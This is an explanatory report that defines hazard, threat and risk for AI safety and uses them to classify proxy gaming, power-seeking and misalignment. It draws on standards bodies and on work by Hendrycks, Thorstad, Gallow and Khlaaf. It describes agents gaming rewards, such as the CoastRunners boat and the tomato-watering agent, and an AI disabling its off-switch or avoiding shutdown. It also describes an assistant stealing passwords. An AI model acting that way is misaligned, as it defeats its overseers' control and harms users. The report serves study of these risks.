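# Hazards, threats and risks in AI safety: telling them apart and why it matters

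## What hazard, threat and risk mean

Hazard, threat and risk are basic terms of risk analysis, which engineers, insurers, disaster planners and security agencies use to work out what could go wrong and how much it matters. A hazard is something with the potential to cause harm. A threat is a hazard that acts with intent against a target. A risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Researchers in AI safety, the study of how artificial intelligence could cause harm and how to prevent it, borrowed these words from older fields. Standards bodies, earthquake scientists and security agencies do not all define them the same way, and AI safety has inherited some of their disagreements.

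Hendrycks's 2025 textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* illustrates the main distinction with a shark. The shark is a hazard, but it poses no risk if nobody goes into the water.

A large shark in a bay is a hazard because it could injure someone. *Exposure* is the extent to which people, property or systems come into contact with the hazard, which here depends on how many people swim, for how long and how far out. *Vulnerability* is how easily those people come to harm. A diver in a steel cage is less vulnerable than a child on an inflatable. *Harm* is the injury itself. *Severity* is how much damage results if the harm occurs, and it is high here because a bite from a large shark can kill. *Risk* combines the probability of that injury with its severity. If the lifeguards close the beach and everyone stays out of the water, exposure and the risk of a bite both drop to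 zero, but the shark is still a hazard.

Hendrycks uses the example of a wet floor to distinguish severity from vulnerability, which are easy to confuse. Severity depends on the floor, since falling on marble hurts more than falling on carpet, while vulnerability depends on characteristics of the person who falls, such as age and bone density. Exposure is how many people cross the floor and how long it stays slippery. Probability, in his usage, is the chance that someone already walking on the floor will slip.

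### Threat, failure mode and incident

Hendrycks defines a threat as a hazard with malicious or adversarial intent. The shark is not a threat in this sense, because it has no plan to hurt anyone. Someone who throws bait into the water beside a crowded beach may well intend harm, and would then be a threat. Hendrycks's examples include a hacker after sensitive data and someone who contaminates the data used to train an AI system so that it later makes harmful decisions. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) had earlier defined a threat slightly more narrowly, as "a hazard with intent to exploit a vulnerability", which adds the idea of a target with a weak spot. Whether an AI system can itself have intent is a separate and harder question.

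A failure mode is a way in which a system can fail, and many failures are harmless. Hendrycks lists a flat tyre, a dropped video call and a leaking valve. A valve that leaks water into a drain may only need repair, but one that leaks something flammable creates a hazard. His failure modes for AI include systems that pursue the wrong goals, and systems that pursue a simplified goal as efficiently as possible regardless of side effects. How dangerous either one is depends on what the system controls. Hazards can also exist without any failure, as a shark does.

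An incident is an event in which a hazard has led to harm, or to an unauthorised effect on the world. A shark bite is an incident, but a shark swimming through a group of bathers without harming them is not. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write product standards, would call the second case a "hazardous event", meaning one that can cause harm. Before that edition, the guide used the term "harmful event", which suggested that the harm had already happened. The part of the definition about unauthorised effects matters mostly for software. A program that enters a computer without permission has caused an incident even if the owner finds nothing missing.

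### Where the older definitions part ways

English speakers did not always make these distinctions. Thomas Blount's 1661 dictionary gives "risk" as another word for hazard, and Samuel Johnson's 1755 dictionary includes the sense of a chance of harm. In French, "risque" can still mean either a hazard or a risk, as the electrotechnical standards body IEC (2013) explained when it expanded a note in its vocabulary.

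The ISO/IEC product-safety guide defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm" and risk as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm". Harm covers injury or damage to people's health and damage to property or the environment. The guide's first edition defined hazard the same way, but defined risk as "the probable rate of occurrence of a hazard causing harm" together with the degree of severity. The guide does not define threat. It deals with misuse of a product under the term "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which covers readily predictable human behaviour and mostly leaves out determined attackers.

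The drafters define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Every product contains hazards, including those that are safe in this sense, so a critic who finds a hazard in a product has not yet shown that it is unsafe. The drafters also prefer that writers avoid using "safe" or "safety" as a label, so that a "safety helmet" becomes a "protective helmet".

A second family of ISO documents, for managers of organisations, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". *Understanding ISO 31000* (Kovalevsky, 2023) gives this definition for the ISO 31000 guidelines, and *Risk Management* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2022) reproduces the companion vocabulary, ISO 31073, as an Indian standard. The effect can be good or bad, so a company that might sell twice as many phones as it planned faces a risk in this sense. The vocabulary concerns risks that organisations face, so harm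 to outsiders counts through its effect on the organisation's objectives, though a note ties those objectives to the needs of all relevant interested parties.

The ISO vocabulary still defines a hazard as a "source of potential harm", and a note adds that it can be a "risk source", the general term for any element with the potential to give rise to risk. It defines a threat as a "potential source of danger, harm, or other undesirable outcome", without mentioning intent. A note then describes a threat as a situation in which loss is *likely* and over which one has little control, which makes likelihood part of the concept. Under the entry for risk, an effect of uncertainty can "create or result in" threats, so a threat can be a result of risk as well as a source of it. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) classifies both hazards and threats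 as types of risk source in its machine-readable vocabulary of AI risks. That is sensible, but the ISO vocabulary states this only for hazards.

Even security agencies define threats without requiring intent. The US Department of Homeland Security's Risk Lexicon, as reproduced by FEMA, the federal disaster agency, defines a threat as a "natural or manmade occurrence, individual, entity, or action" with the potential to harm life, property, the environment and so on, so a hurricane counts as a threat. Homeland Security can still mark intent with an adjective. DHS (2010) lists the term "accidental hazard", and IADC's *Vulnerability (degree)*, a glossary page from the drilling contractors' association, reprints a lexicon entry about the risk of an "intentional hazard". According to that entry, analysts commonly measure vulnerability to such a hazard as the likelihood that an attack succeeds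 once somebody attempts it. This likelihood is a different quantity from the frailty of the person who slips on the wet floor.

Computer security also uses "threat" to cover accidents as well as attacks. Under one definition on the IT Law Wiki, a "threat agent" can exploit a weakness intentionally or unintentionally. SP 800-30, the guide to risk assessment from the US standards institute NIST, lists human error, equipment failure and natural disaster as sources of threat alongside adversaries. O'Reilly's *Terminology*, a chapter from a textbook on risk assessment, treats threat and hazard as analogous. Readers of official documents should probably assume that "threat" has this wide sense unless the context rules it out.

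Definitions differ on whether something can be a hazard when nobody is exposed to it. Under ISO/IEC's definition, a shark off an empty beach would be a hazard, and there would be a "hazardous situation" once somebody was swimming near it. For Keith Smith, a writer on environmental hazards, natural processes become hazards only when people and their possessions get in the way. The occupational safety standard ISO 45001, whose definition ERA's *Hazard* reproduces for the railway sector, is somewhere between the two, since its hazards can include "circumstances with the potential for exposure" that lead to injury. The difference matters for AI because some of the systems people argue about have no users yet. A model that never leaves the laboratory, and affects nobody there, is not a hazard on Smith's view but can already be one on ISO/IEC's.

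Authors also differ in where they include exposure when they assess risk. ISO/IEC count it as part of the probability of harm. Hendrycks treats it as a separate factor in his wet floor example, but a couple of pages earlier he attributes the low risk of a volcano in an uninhabited area to low *severity*. Any of these choices works within a single analysis, but two analysts who compare their figures for "probability" or "severity" can go wrong if they don't check where each included exposure.

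A larger source of confusion is that some fields include probability in the definition of hazard. Seismologists define seismic hazard as the probability that an earthquake will shake a given area harder than a given threshold within a given period. Volcanologists define volcanic hazard in much the same way. In both fields, as in disaster research generally, risk combines hazard with exposure (the people and buildings in the area) and vulnerability (how easily they would be harmed). The UN's disaster office describes each hazard by its location, intensity, frequency and probability, whereas ISO/IEC's guide applies probability to the harm. A seismologist who calls the hazard in a town high therefore means that strong shaking is comparatively likely there, while a product engineer who calls a hazard serious usually means only that it could do a lot of damage.

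AI researchers have adopted both usages, sometimes within one text. Hendrycks defines a hazard without mentioning probability, then uses "intrinsic hazard level" to mean probability and severity together. Hendrycks and Mazeika define a hazard as a source of danger, but in their risk formula "Hazard" stands for severity and prevalence.

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer behind much of modern system safety, places the hazard in the system rather than in an object. She defines it as a system state, or a set of conditions, that will lead to a loss in worst-case surroundings. Two airliners closer together than the rules allow are in a hazardous state whether or not they collide. In the bay, the hazard would be bathers outside the net, and the shark would be part of the worst-case surroundings. This definition appeals to engineers because they can control the hazard, here by deciding where the net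 goes, even though they can't control the shark.

### Definitions written for AI

Hendrycks and Mazeika defined their terms because they thought the literature on existential risk from AI relied on "a form of inchoate hazard analysis". They separate inherent hazards, which are part of a system as dangerous materials are part of a chemical plant, from systemic hazards, which come from the wider organisation and society, such as poor management or a weak safety culture. These definitions are about as clear as any in the field, but even Hendrycks and Mazeika use the terms loosely. They present "speculative hazards and failure modes" as a single list. In the later textbook, Hendrycks calls proxy gaming (scoring well on a measurable stand-in for a goal in ways that defeat the goal) a risk, a threat and a hazard in one short passage.

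Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2023) write from an industry perspective in *AI Hazard Management*. They find the ISO/IEC definition of a hazard too abstract to apply directly to AI, and define an AI hazard as an underlying cause of a system's inability to maintain its intended function. Their example is a self-driving car whose software detects darker-skinned pedestrians less reliably than lighter-skinned ones. In their scheme, the uneven detection is the risk. Possible hazards behind it include biased training data, a badly chosen performance measure, and overfitting, where a model fits its training examples so closely that it performs poorly on new ones.

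This definition is practical for a developer who wants a list of things to fix, but it is both too broad and too narrow for general use. It includes flaws that can be harmless, such as severe overfitting in a program that sorts holiday photographs. It leaves out a model that finds security holes for anyone who asks, which may be working exactly as its makers intended and still have plenty of potential for harm. ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, is also too narrow, because it ties a hazard to malfunctioning behaviour.

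European law follows the product-safety tradition. The EU AI Act, as quoted by Golpayegani and colleagues, defines risk in almost the same words as the ISO/IEC guide, as the probability of harm combined with its severity. They note that, unlike ISO 31073, the Act covers only negative effects and focuses on people's health, safety and fundamental rights rather than an organisation's objectives. If a hiring tool rejects qualified women and nobody finds out, for example, the firm may still meet all its objectives even though the applicants were harmed. Golpayegani and colleagues turned to standards wherever the Act gave no definition, so they took their definitions of hazard and threat from ISO 31073.

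The International AI Safety Report, which a panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio prepares for governments, also defined risk in 2025 as a combination of probability and severity. It defined a hazard as an event or activity that could cause harm, so strictly speaking the hazard would be the shark's hunting rather than the shark itself.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, goes further in that direction. In its 2024 terminology, an "AI incident" is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm, such as an injury, the disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of human rights. An "AI hazard" is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. It is therefore something like a near miss, a dated episode that an analyst can enter in a database. The Center for Security and Emerging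 Technology, whose framework grew out of work on AI incidents, makes a similar distinction. Golpayegani and colleagues report that it calls actual harm a "harm event" and reasonable potential harm a "harm issue".

The word "plausibly" in the OECD definition also sets a minimum likelihood, which the ISO/IEC definition lacks. A yearly count of OECD hazards is a count of episodes, so it can double because journalists started to look harder, even if the systems are no more dangerous than before.

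### The definitions used from here on

A committee of the US National Academies recommended that government agencies writing about risk analysis consider using the definitions in its lexicon, or else explain at the start why they use others. The table compares the main definitions, and the last row gives the ones this report uses from here on.

| Source | Hazard | Threat | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
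| ISO/IEC, product safety | Potential source of harm | No entry | Probability of harm combined with its severity |
| ISO 31073, from the Bureau of Indian Standards | Source of potential harm | Potential source of danger or harm, with loss likely; no intent needed | Effect of uncertainty on objectives, good or bad |
| US Homeland Security, from FEMA and IADC | Can be intentional | Any occurrence, person or action with the potential to harm, natural ones included | Potential for an unwanted outcome, by likelihood and consequences |
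| Hendrycks and Mazeika | Source of danger with the potential to harm | Hazard with intent to exploit a vulnerability | Hazard, exposure and vulnerability in combination |
| EU AI Act, from Golpayegani and colleagues | Taken from ISO 31073 | Taken from ISO 31073 | Probability of harm combined with its severity |
| **From here on** | Something with the potential to cause harm, whether or not anyone comes into contact with it | Hazard that acts with intent against a target | Probability of a harm combined with its severity |

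The definition of hazard is the ISO/IEC one, with the explicit addition that a hazard can exist when nobody is exposed to it, as on the empty beach. It allows researchers to report what they found in a system before its release without taking a position on how likely any harm is. But it also makes hazards very common. Kitchen knives and flights of stairs are both hazards, so calling something a hazard conveys little information on its own.

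This report defines threat more narrowly than most official sources do because adversaries adapt. Unlike a storm, a burglar looks for an unlocked window, and when the owner locks it he tries the next one. Past frequencies are therefore a poorer guide to attacks than to accidents, and using one word for both would hide that difference. Homeland Security's example of a hurricane is a hazard in the terms used here, and quotations that use "threat" in the wide sense need a note saying so.

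In this report, risk covers only harm. ISO's broader notion suits a company weighing its own gains against its losses, but it fits bystanders badly, because they can be harmed without having had a say in the objectives. The report also separates exposure and vulnerability from probability and severity where the evidence allows, because different people control them. For example, the owner of a beach can reduce swimmers' exposure to sharks by closing it, but can do little about how severe a bite would be.

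Claims about AI need two more terms. *Capability* is what a system can do. *Propensity* is how readily, under stated conditions, it does something it can do. For example, a model may be able to write a convincing fraudulent email but almost never do so unless a user asks.

*Existential risk* means a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. "Existential" describes only the severity of the outcome, so the probability can be high or extremely low.

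## How to classify proxy gaming, power-seeking and misalignment

Proxy gaming, power-seeking and misalignment come up in most arguments about dangerous AI, and writers call each of them a hazard, a threat or a risk without necessarily intending a distinction. "This model cheats on its tests" and "cheating of this kind will kill two of the hospital's patients a year" are different kinds of claim about the same behaviour, so it is easier to classify statements before terms. The five questions below follow from the definitions in the previous section, but the procedure does not come from any standard or textbook.

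1. What is the harm, and who would suffer it?
2. Would the statement still be true if nobody came into contact with the system? If so, and if it names a harm, it asserts a hazard.
3. Does it describe someone or something pursuing a target? If so, it asserts a threat.
4. Does it give both the likelihood of the harm and its severity? If so, it asserts a risk.
5. Does it report harm, or an unauthorised effect, that has already happened? If so, it reports an incident.

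Suppose a hospital uses a program to decide the order in which it treats patients. "The program can put urgent cases at the back of the queue" describes a hazard, and would be true even of an unused copy on a laptop. "A former employee is altering the program to delay the director's patients" describes a threat. "About one urgent patient in 2,000 will wait an extra day, and a tenth of those will need intensive care" describes a risk, and would be false if the hospital switched the program off. "Last Tuesday the program delayed a man with appendicitis, and his appendix burst" describes an incident.

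People often skip the first question. "The program ignores the date of referral" is also true of the copy on the laptop, but it describes at most a failure mode until somebody explains which patients would suffer and how. Many statements about AI also leave out who would be harmed and how.

The fourth question needs two answers, a severity and a likelihood, and Khlaaf (2023) illustrates both in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. Her example hazard is a language model whose text carries biases that harm or benefit some groups more than others. She rates the severity as "critical", a level that includes discrimination leading to physical or mental injury to several people, and puts the likelihood between one in 1,000 and one in ten. These figures are only illustrative, but they are easier to check or dispute than the statement "the model is biased".

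### Proxy gaming

Machine-learning systems need a measurable target to learn from. Many things people want, such as a good education or a fair decision, are hard to measure, so developers choose a proxy, a number they expect to rise and fall with the real goal. A system games the proxy when it raises the number in a way that undermines the goal.

The standard example of proxy gaming is from 2016, when researchers at OpenAI trained an AI agent to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. They wanted it to finish the course quickly, but they rewarded it for points, which players earn by hitting targets along the way. The agent found a loop where it could keep hitting the same three targets. It crashed into other boats, sometimes caught fire and never finished the race, yet it scored more than it could have by following the course.

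Some made-up scores show how the proxy diverged from the goal. Suppose that drifting about earns nothing, finishing the race earns 1,000 points, and circling the targets earns 1,200. As long as training has found only drifting and racing, the score ranks them correctly, and an agent that learns from it becomes a better racer. Once training finds circling, the same score ranks it above racing, even though the circling boat never finishes. This happens because the search has gone on long enough to reach a strategy that the score ranks wrongly, not because the developers have changed the score.

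Hendrycks calls the effort put into maximising a proxy *optimisation pressure*. It grows with the incentives, the ability of the person or system doing the maximising, and the time available. In CoastRunners, the agent at first learned to steer by chasing points, and the points stopped being useful only under more pressure. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people rely on it to control something. Hendrycks thinks the popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is too simple because some proxies withstand much more pressure than others.

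People game proxies too. In 1902 the French administration in Hanoi paid a bounty for dead rats and accepted the tail as proof, so residents cut off tails and let the rats go, or bred rats for their tails. Changing the measure can also fail. *Rogue AIs*, a chapter from a longer overview of catastrophic AI risks, retells a well-known story in which Soviet planners judged nail factories by the number of nails and got tiny, useless ones, then switched to weight and got giant, useless ones.

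A perfect proxy is hard to find for three reasons. First, a simple measure leaves things out. When YouTube recommended videos by how long people watched them, some creators turned to misleading titles and more extreme material. Second, errors build up when an organisation divides a goal into smaller ones. In one of Hendrycks's examples, a company wants long-term profit, measures it by quarterly sales, and then measures its sales staff by the number of calls they make, so the staff make a lot of short, pointless calls. Third, fixed measures go out of date as whoever is gaming them adapts.

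Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, drew on a collection of more than 70 examples and judged the evidence that AI systems game proxies to be strong. Most of the clear cases came from games and simulations. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, recounts one in which developers rewarded an agent for leaving few visibly unwatered tomatoes. The agent put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. In another, a system meant to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one earned reward based on the height of the red brick's top. It stood the red brick on its end and let it fall.

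These examples show that proxy gaming happens, but not how often. A list of 70 cases can't give a rate because it leaves out the training runs in which nothing odd occurred. To measure a useful rate for a current model, testers would need to run a known number of attempts at a stated set of tasks, then report what they counted as gaming and how they detected it. Without those details, readers could mistake a model that had become harder to catch for one that had improved.

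A rate should also be reported with the date it was measured. Hadshar describes an experiment in which more capable agents strayed further from the intended goal when the reward was wrong, sometimes quite suddenly. If that holds more widely, a low rate in one model is only weak evidence about its successor. Classification is also sometimes uncertain. A language model that states a falsehood may be gaming a reward for plausible text, or it may not have learned the answer.

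The CoastRunners agent's behaviour was only a failure mode, because the boats were in a video game and nobody was harmed. A health-care program in the United States did cause harm. It was meant to find patients who needed extra care, and it used their past medical costs as a measure of how ill they were. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so the program rated Black patients as healthier than they were. *Rogue AIs* reports that it identified fewer than half as many Black patients for extra care as it should have. This is a borderline case of proxy gaming, because the program simply predicted costs and did not exploit a loophole. But predicting costs defeated the program's purpose of finding the patients who needed extra care. It was also an incident, because patients went without care.

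Proxy gaming is therefore best classified as a failure mode, which is also how Hendrycks introduces it. It becomes a hazard when the proxy controls something people depend on. It does not require an intention to harm, so it is not a threat in the sense used here.

The boat example had no attacker, but somebody can also exploit a faulty measure on purpose, and that person is a threat. Hendrycks gives the example of a program that sorts inputs into two classes, A and B. It takes ten numbers, multiplies each by 1 or −1, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The original input gives a total of −3, which means a 5% probability of class A. An attacker who can shift every number by just 0.5 can raise the total by 5, to 2, which raises the probability to 88%. In a version with one input, the same size of shift only moves the probability from 88% to 82%, so having many inputs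 makes the program more vulnerable.

Anyone making a risk claim about proxy gaming also has to state how often it happens in real use, how likely people are to notice it in time, and what the system controls. For the health-care program, that would mean estimating how many patients missed out on care and how much their health worsened as a result.

### Power-seeking

Hendrycks describes power broadly as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, so seeking it can be harmless. A digital assistant gains a little power when it learns more about its user's work in order to help, and also when it steals the user's passwords to finish a task. Hadshar follows the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and reserves "power-seeking" for cases like the stolen passwords, where a system gains or keeps power in ways its designers did not intend because its objectives are flawed. Power-seeking in this sense is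 always misaligned. Readers who see a claim that power-seeking is common therefore need to check whether it includes cases like the helpful assistant.

Hendrycks also gives a formula for what he calls prospective power:

*Power(π, s) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ |I(sₜ)| ]*

Here π is the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, and *s* is its starting situation. *I(sₜ)* is the impact it has at step *t*, in whatever unit the analyst cares about, such as money or wellbeing. The discount factor γ determines how much weight later impact gets. *E* is an average over the ways events might unfold if the agent follows its policy. Since the formula uses what an agent would actually do, a highly capable agent that rarely acts gets a low score. The formula combines capability and propensity, so a low score could mean that an agent is unable to have much impact or merely that it is unlikely to.

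#### The instrumental argument

The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that some things are useful for almost any goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. It can't fetch coffee once it's switched off, so it has a reason to disable its off-switch even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this idea into the *instrumental convergence thesis*. He lists preserving oneself, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources as useful for a wide range of final goals, and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

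Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects to the inference. He writes that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and he might fail. Likewise, an AI system whose only goal was to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to hoard resources first, since that would delay the delivery. What a system will do depends on whether something is worth pursuing, which is a separate question from whether it is worth having.

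Hendrycks takes catastrophic risk from AI seriously but makes the same distinction. A driver who hates traffic could run for president to get a motorcade, but avoiding rush hour would work better. Other agents may also retaliate against one that takes too much power. Hendrycks and Gallow both point out that "power is useful" is close to a tautology if power means the ability to get what one wants.

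Thorstad separates three claims. *Goal Realization* says that some things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goals, across a wide range of goals. *Goal Pursuit* says that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* adds that they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The earlier claims can hold without the later ones. Hardly anyone who likes money wants to rule the world, and Thorstad, who would find money useful, wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

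In this report's terms, Goal Realization is a claim about an incentive, Goal Pursuit is about a propensity, and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is about both a propensity and the severity of its consequences. Evidence for Goal Realization doesn't support the other two without a further claim about how the agent weighs power against everything else it values.

A full risk claim, such as Carlsmith's, needs much more than instrumental convergence. As Thorstad presents it, Carlsmith argues that by 2070 it will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, that there will be strong incentives to build them, and that aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. He then argues that some misaligned agents will seek power over people, that this will grow into the disempowerment of humanity, and that this disempowerment will be an existential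 catastrophe. Carlsmith attaches probabilities to these steps, which makes his version a risk claim. Instrumental convergence mainly supports the steps about the difficulty of alignment and about power-seeking.

#### What the theorems establish

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to formalize the argument mathematically, partly to answer some researchers' objection that AI systems need not have human-like instincts for power. Their theorem concerns Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. A reward function assigns those rewards, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that earns as much reward as possible. They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open. Many environments where somebody can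 shut down or destroy the agent have these symmetries.

Suppose, for example, that an agent can settle permanently in any of four states. One is "off", and the agent can reach the other three only if it avoids shutdown. If it maximizes its average reward over a very long time, it will settle in the state with the highest reward. Across all the ways to assign four rewards to the four states, "off" gets the highest reward in a quarter of them if no two rewards are equal, so the agent avoids shutdown in the other three-quarters.

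In a toy environment like this one, the original proof guaranteed only that at least half of reward functions favour staying on. It paired each reward function that favours "off" with one that favours staying on, made by swapping the rewards for "off" and another resting state. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, raised the guarantee to three-quarters by counting all the alternatives to "off", and the guaranteed share grows with the number of alternatives. They suggest that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one in a million reward functions of the kind they consider would make it best to die immediately.

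These fractions are shares of reward functions, not probabilities that an AI system will resist shutdown. Developers do not choose reward functions at random, so estimating that probability for a real system would require knowing which goals its training tends to produce. The theorem also describes optimal policies, whereas real systems learn imperfect ones. Turner's later *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defends optimal policies as a reasonable way to formalise "highly intelligent agents" and deals with learned policies in a separate chapter.

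Keeping options open is also very different from taking over. An agent that stays switched on because this gives it more options has "power" in the theorem's sense, but it may have harmed nobody. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argued that leading theorems of this kind face five challenges, and in the later paper he argues that Turner and colleagues' result does not establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The theorem does answer the narrower objection about instincts, because the tendency comes from the structure of the environment and does not depend on a humanlike lust for power.

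Gallow uses decision theory to imagine a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are unknown. He represents each possible set of desires as a function that assigns a number to every way the world could be, with higher numbers for worlds that satisfy her more. He then treats her desires as a random draw from all such functions and asks what she would rationally choose. For any two actions with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second. A story about an AI that does or doesn't seek power therefore proves little, and the question has to be how likely such an agent is to seek power.

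His test for a "convergent" means is weak. If Sia has *n* options, an action passes if she has a better than 1 in *n* chance of choosing it. With five options, for example, an action she has a 25% chance of choosing would pass, although she would choose something else three times out of four. Even so, Gallow finds only that Sia leans towards choices that leave less to chance, that preserve her desires, or that give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources, and concludes that his results at best weakly support Bostrom's expectation of catastrophe.

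Other philosophers dispute the bias towards preserving desires. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

Gallow accepts the random draw for the sake of argument but has doubts about it. A system trained for a task seems more likely to have that task as its goal than a goal picked at random. Training could therefore make power-seeking rarer than his results suggest, or much more common if a developer trains a system to make as much money as it can. As Hendrycks notes, some people will probably give AI systems open-ended instructions like that, and those instructions would be enough to explain why the systems seek power.

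Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between the two camps. He finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal but thinks it may be of limited use for prediction, since one can't always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing what it ultimately wants. The claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, which are also the agents that could do the most damage.

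Whether an AI system seeks power depends on its surroundings as well as the system itself. Hendrycks borrows from structural realism, a theory of international relations in which states seek power because no higher authority will protect them. AI systems might be in a similar position if they aimed to preserve themselves, had nobody to protect them, could come to harm, planned rationally over long periods and were unsure of one another's intentions. He adds that these conditions may not always hold. An assistant running on a company's guarded server meets few of them, while a system running outside anyone's control might meet them all.

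#### Evidence and class

Hadshar's 2023 review found little direct evidence of power-seeking. In one experiment, OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek, and the hiders learned to build shelters out of objects although nobody rewarded them for using tools. *Rogue AIs* treats this as an instrumental goal that made the agents more powerful. But a shelter is also a way to hide, so the experiment does not show a system gaining power in ways its designers would object to. Hadshar cites early experiments in which larger language models were more likely to express a wish to gain power or avoid shutdown, which is different from acting on one.

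Hadshar found no public example of misaligned power-seeking and called the overall evidence "concerning but inconclusive". The review included interviews with six existential risk researchers, several of whom said their concern rested mostly on conceptual arguments. The review predates the AI agents of 2025 and 2026, so its finding of no public examples applies to 2023, not to current systems.

A tendency to seek power is a hazard, even in a system that is never used outside the laboratory. *Rogue AIs* describes power-seeking systems with goals separate from ours as "actively adversarial" because they might resist people's efforts to deal with them, unlike an oil spill. Such a system would be a threat if an AI system can have intent in the relevant sense. Anyone making a claim about the risk would need to state how often the system seeks power in the conditions where people will use it, how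 much it could gain, what could stop it, and what harm would follow.

### Misalignment

Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Other definitions focus on either goals or behaviour. The philosophers Richard Ngo and Adam Bales, as quoted by Thorstad, call goals misaligned if they are "undesirable from a human perspective". Carlsmith's definition covers unintended behaviour that comes from problems with a system's objectives. The difference matters in testing because testers can observe behaviour but usually have to infer goals.

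A mismatch can arise from a faulty reward, as in CoastRunners. It can also arise from *goal misgeneralisation*, where a system performs well in training but has learned a goal that produces the wrong behaviour in new conditions. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to value collecting keys as well. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees as fast as possible where trees were plentiful, and caused deforestation when its developers put it in a different environment. In cases like these, the reward may have been sensible, but training didn't distinguish the intended goal from a similar one.

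Researchers disagree about how misalignment relates to safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide safety research into four areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. In their view, alignment research makes systems less hazardous by addressing problems such as power-seeking, dishonesty and hazardous goals. In their risk formula, it reduces the prevalence and severity of hazards inherent in the model.

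In a paper published by the security firm Trail of Bits, Khlaaf argues that this puts alignment in the wrong category. Engineers call a statement of what a system must do to satisfy its stakeholders' intent a *system requirement*. She argues that aligning a system with human values is one such requirement, because the values and intentions are those of stakeholders. Safety means preventing a system from affecting its surroundings in undesirable or harmful ways, and a system can do exactly what its makers intend and still cause harm. She believes that AI developers have avoided their responsibility for safety by treating it as the same thing as a system doing what they intended.

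In her example, a self-driving car might have a system requirement to move into the correct lane before a turn. A safety requirement might be that it must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car that swerves into the correct lane in front of a motorcyclist meets the first requirement but breaks the second.

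A misaligned system can be harmless. Thorstad imagines one that places slightly too much value on situations in which people drink green tea. It is misaligned, but it is hard to see who would suffer. The real agent that hoards keys in a game is equally harmless. Misalignment alone is therefore not enough to make a system a hazard. This conclusion contradicts any writer who calls every misaligned system dangerous, but Hendrycks and Mazeika could accept it, because they say that alignment research focuses on *hazardous* goals.

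The second case is a system that is a hazard even though it does what its operators want. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes how researchers in 2022 changed a program for designing non-toxic drugs so that it rewarded toxicity. Within six hours it had produced 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents, including the nerve agent VX and new molecules that may be deadlier than any known chemical weapon.

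Khlaaf is right, then, that alignment does not guarantee safety, at least if "aligned" means aligned with the people in charge of the system. If it means aligned with *humanity*, a program for designing nerve agents is not aligned, so it is no longer a counterexample. But this definition makes alignment much harder to check, because somebody has to work out what humanity wants from a chemistry program. Even under this definition, Khlaaf argues, a system still needs a separate risk assessment, because well-intentioned designers may not have thought of every harm.

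Her stronger claim, that alignment should not count even as a part of safety, is less convincing. If a self-driving car prioritizes arriving early over avoiding pedestrians, correcting its goals makes the road safer. Khlaaf herself includes harm from failed attempts to meet an intention within safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika also do not claim that alignment is sufficient for safety. They assign malicious use of AI systems, such as the nerve-agent program, to systemic safety.

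The remaining disagreement is mostly about the burden of proof. On Hendrycks and Mazeika's approach, a researcher who makes a model more honest can fairly claim to have improved safety, whereas on Khlaaf's, the researcher first has to name a harm and show that it is now less likely or less severe. Her approach is better for judging a particular product, because an assessor has to say what could happen to whom. It is harder to apply to research on general-purpose models, which have too many possible uses to list. Khlaaf recognises this difficulty and proposes that assessors first define the conditions in which a system is meant to operate.

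#### From a mismatch to a catastrophe

The green-tea example also shows that misalignment comes in degrees. Thorstad argues that misalignment can support a claim of existential risk only if it is far more serious than a small error in the goals. He suggests two forms this could take. In *catastrophic underweighting*, a system gives far too little weight to the badness of some kinds of human disempowerment. In *rapid swamping*, it values some goal so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the loss of human control.

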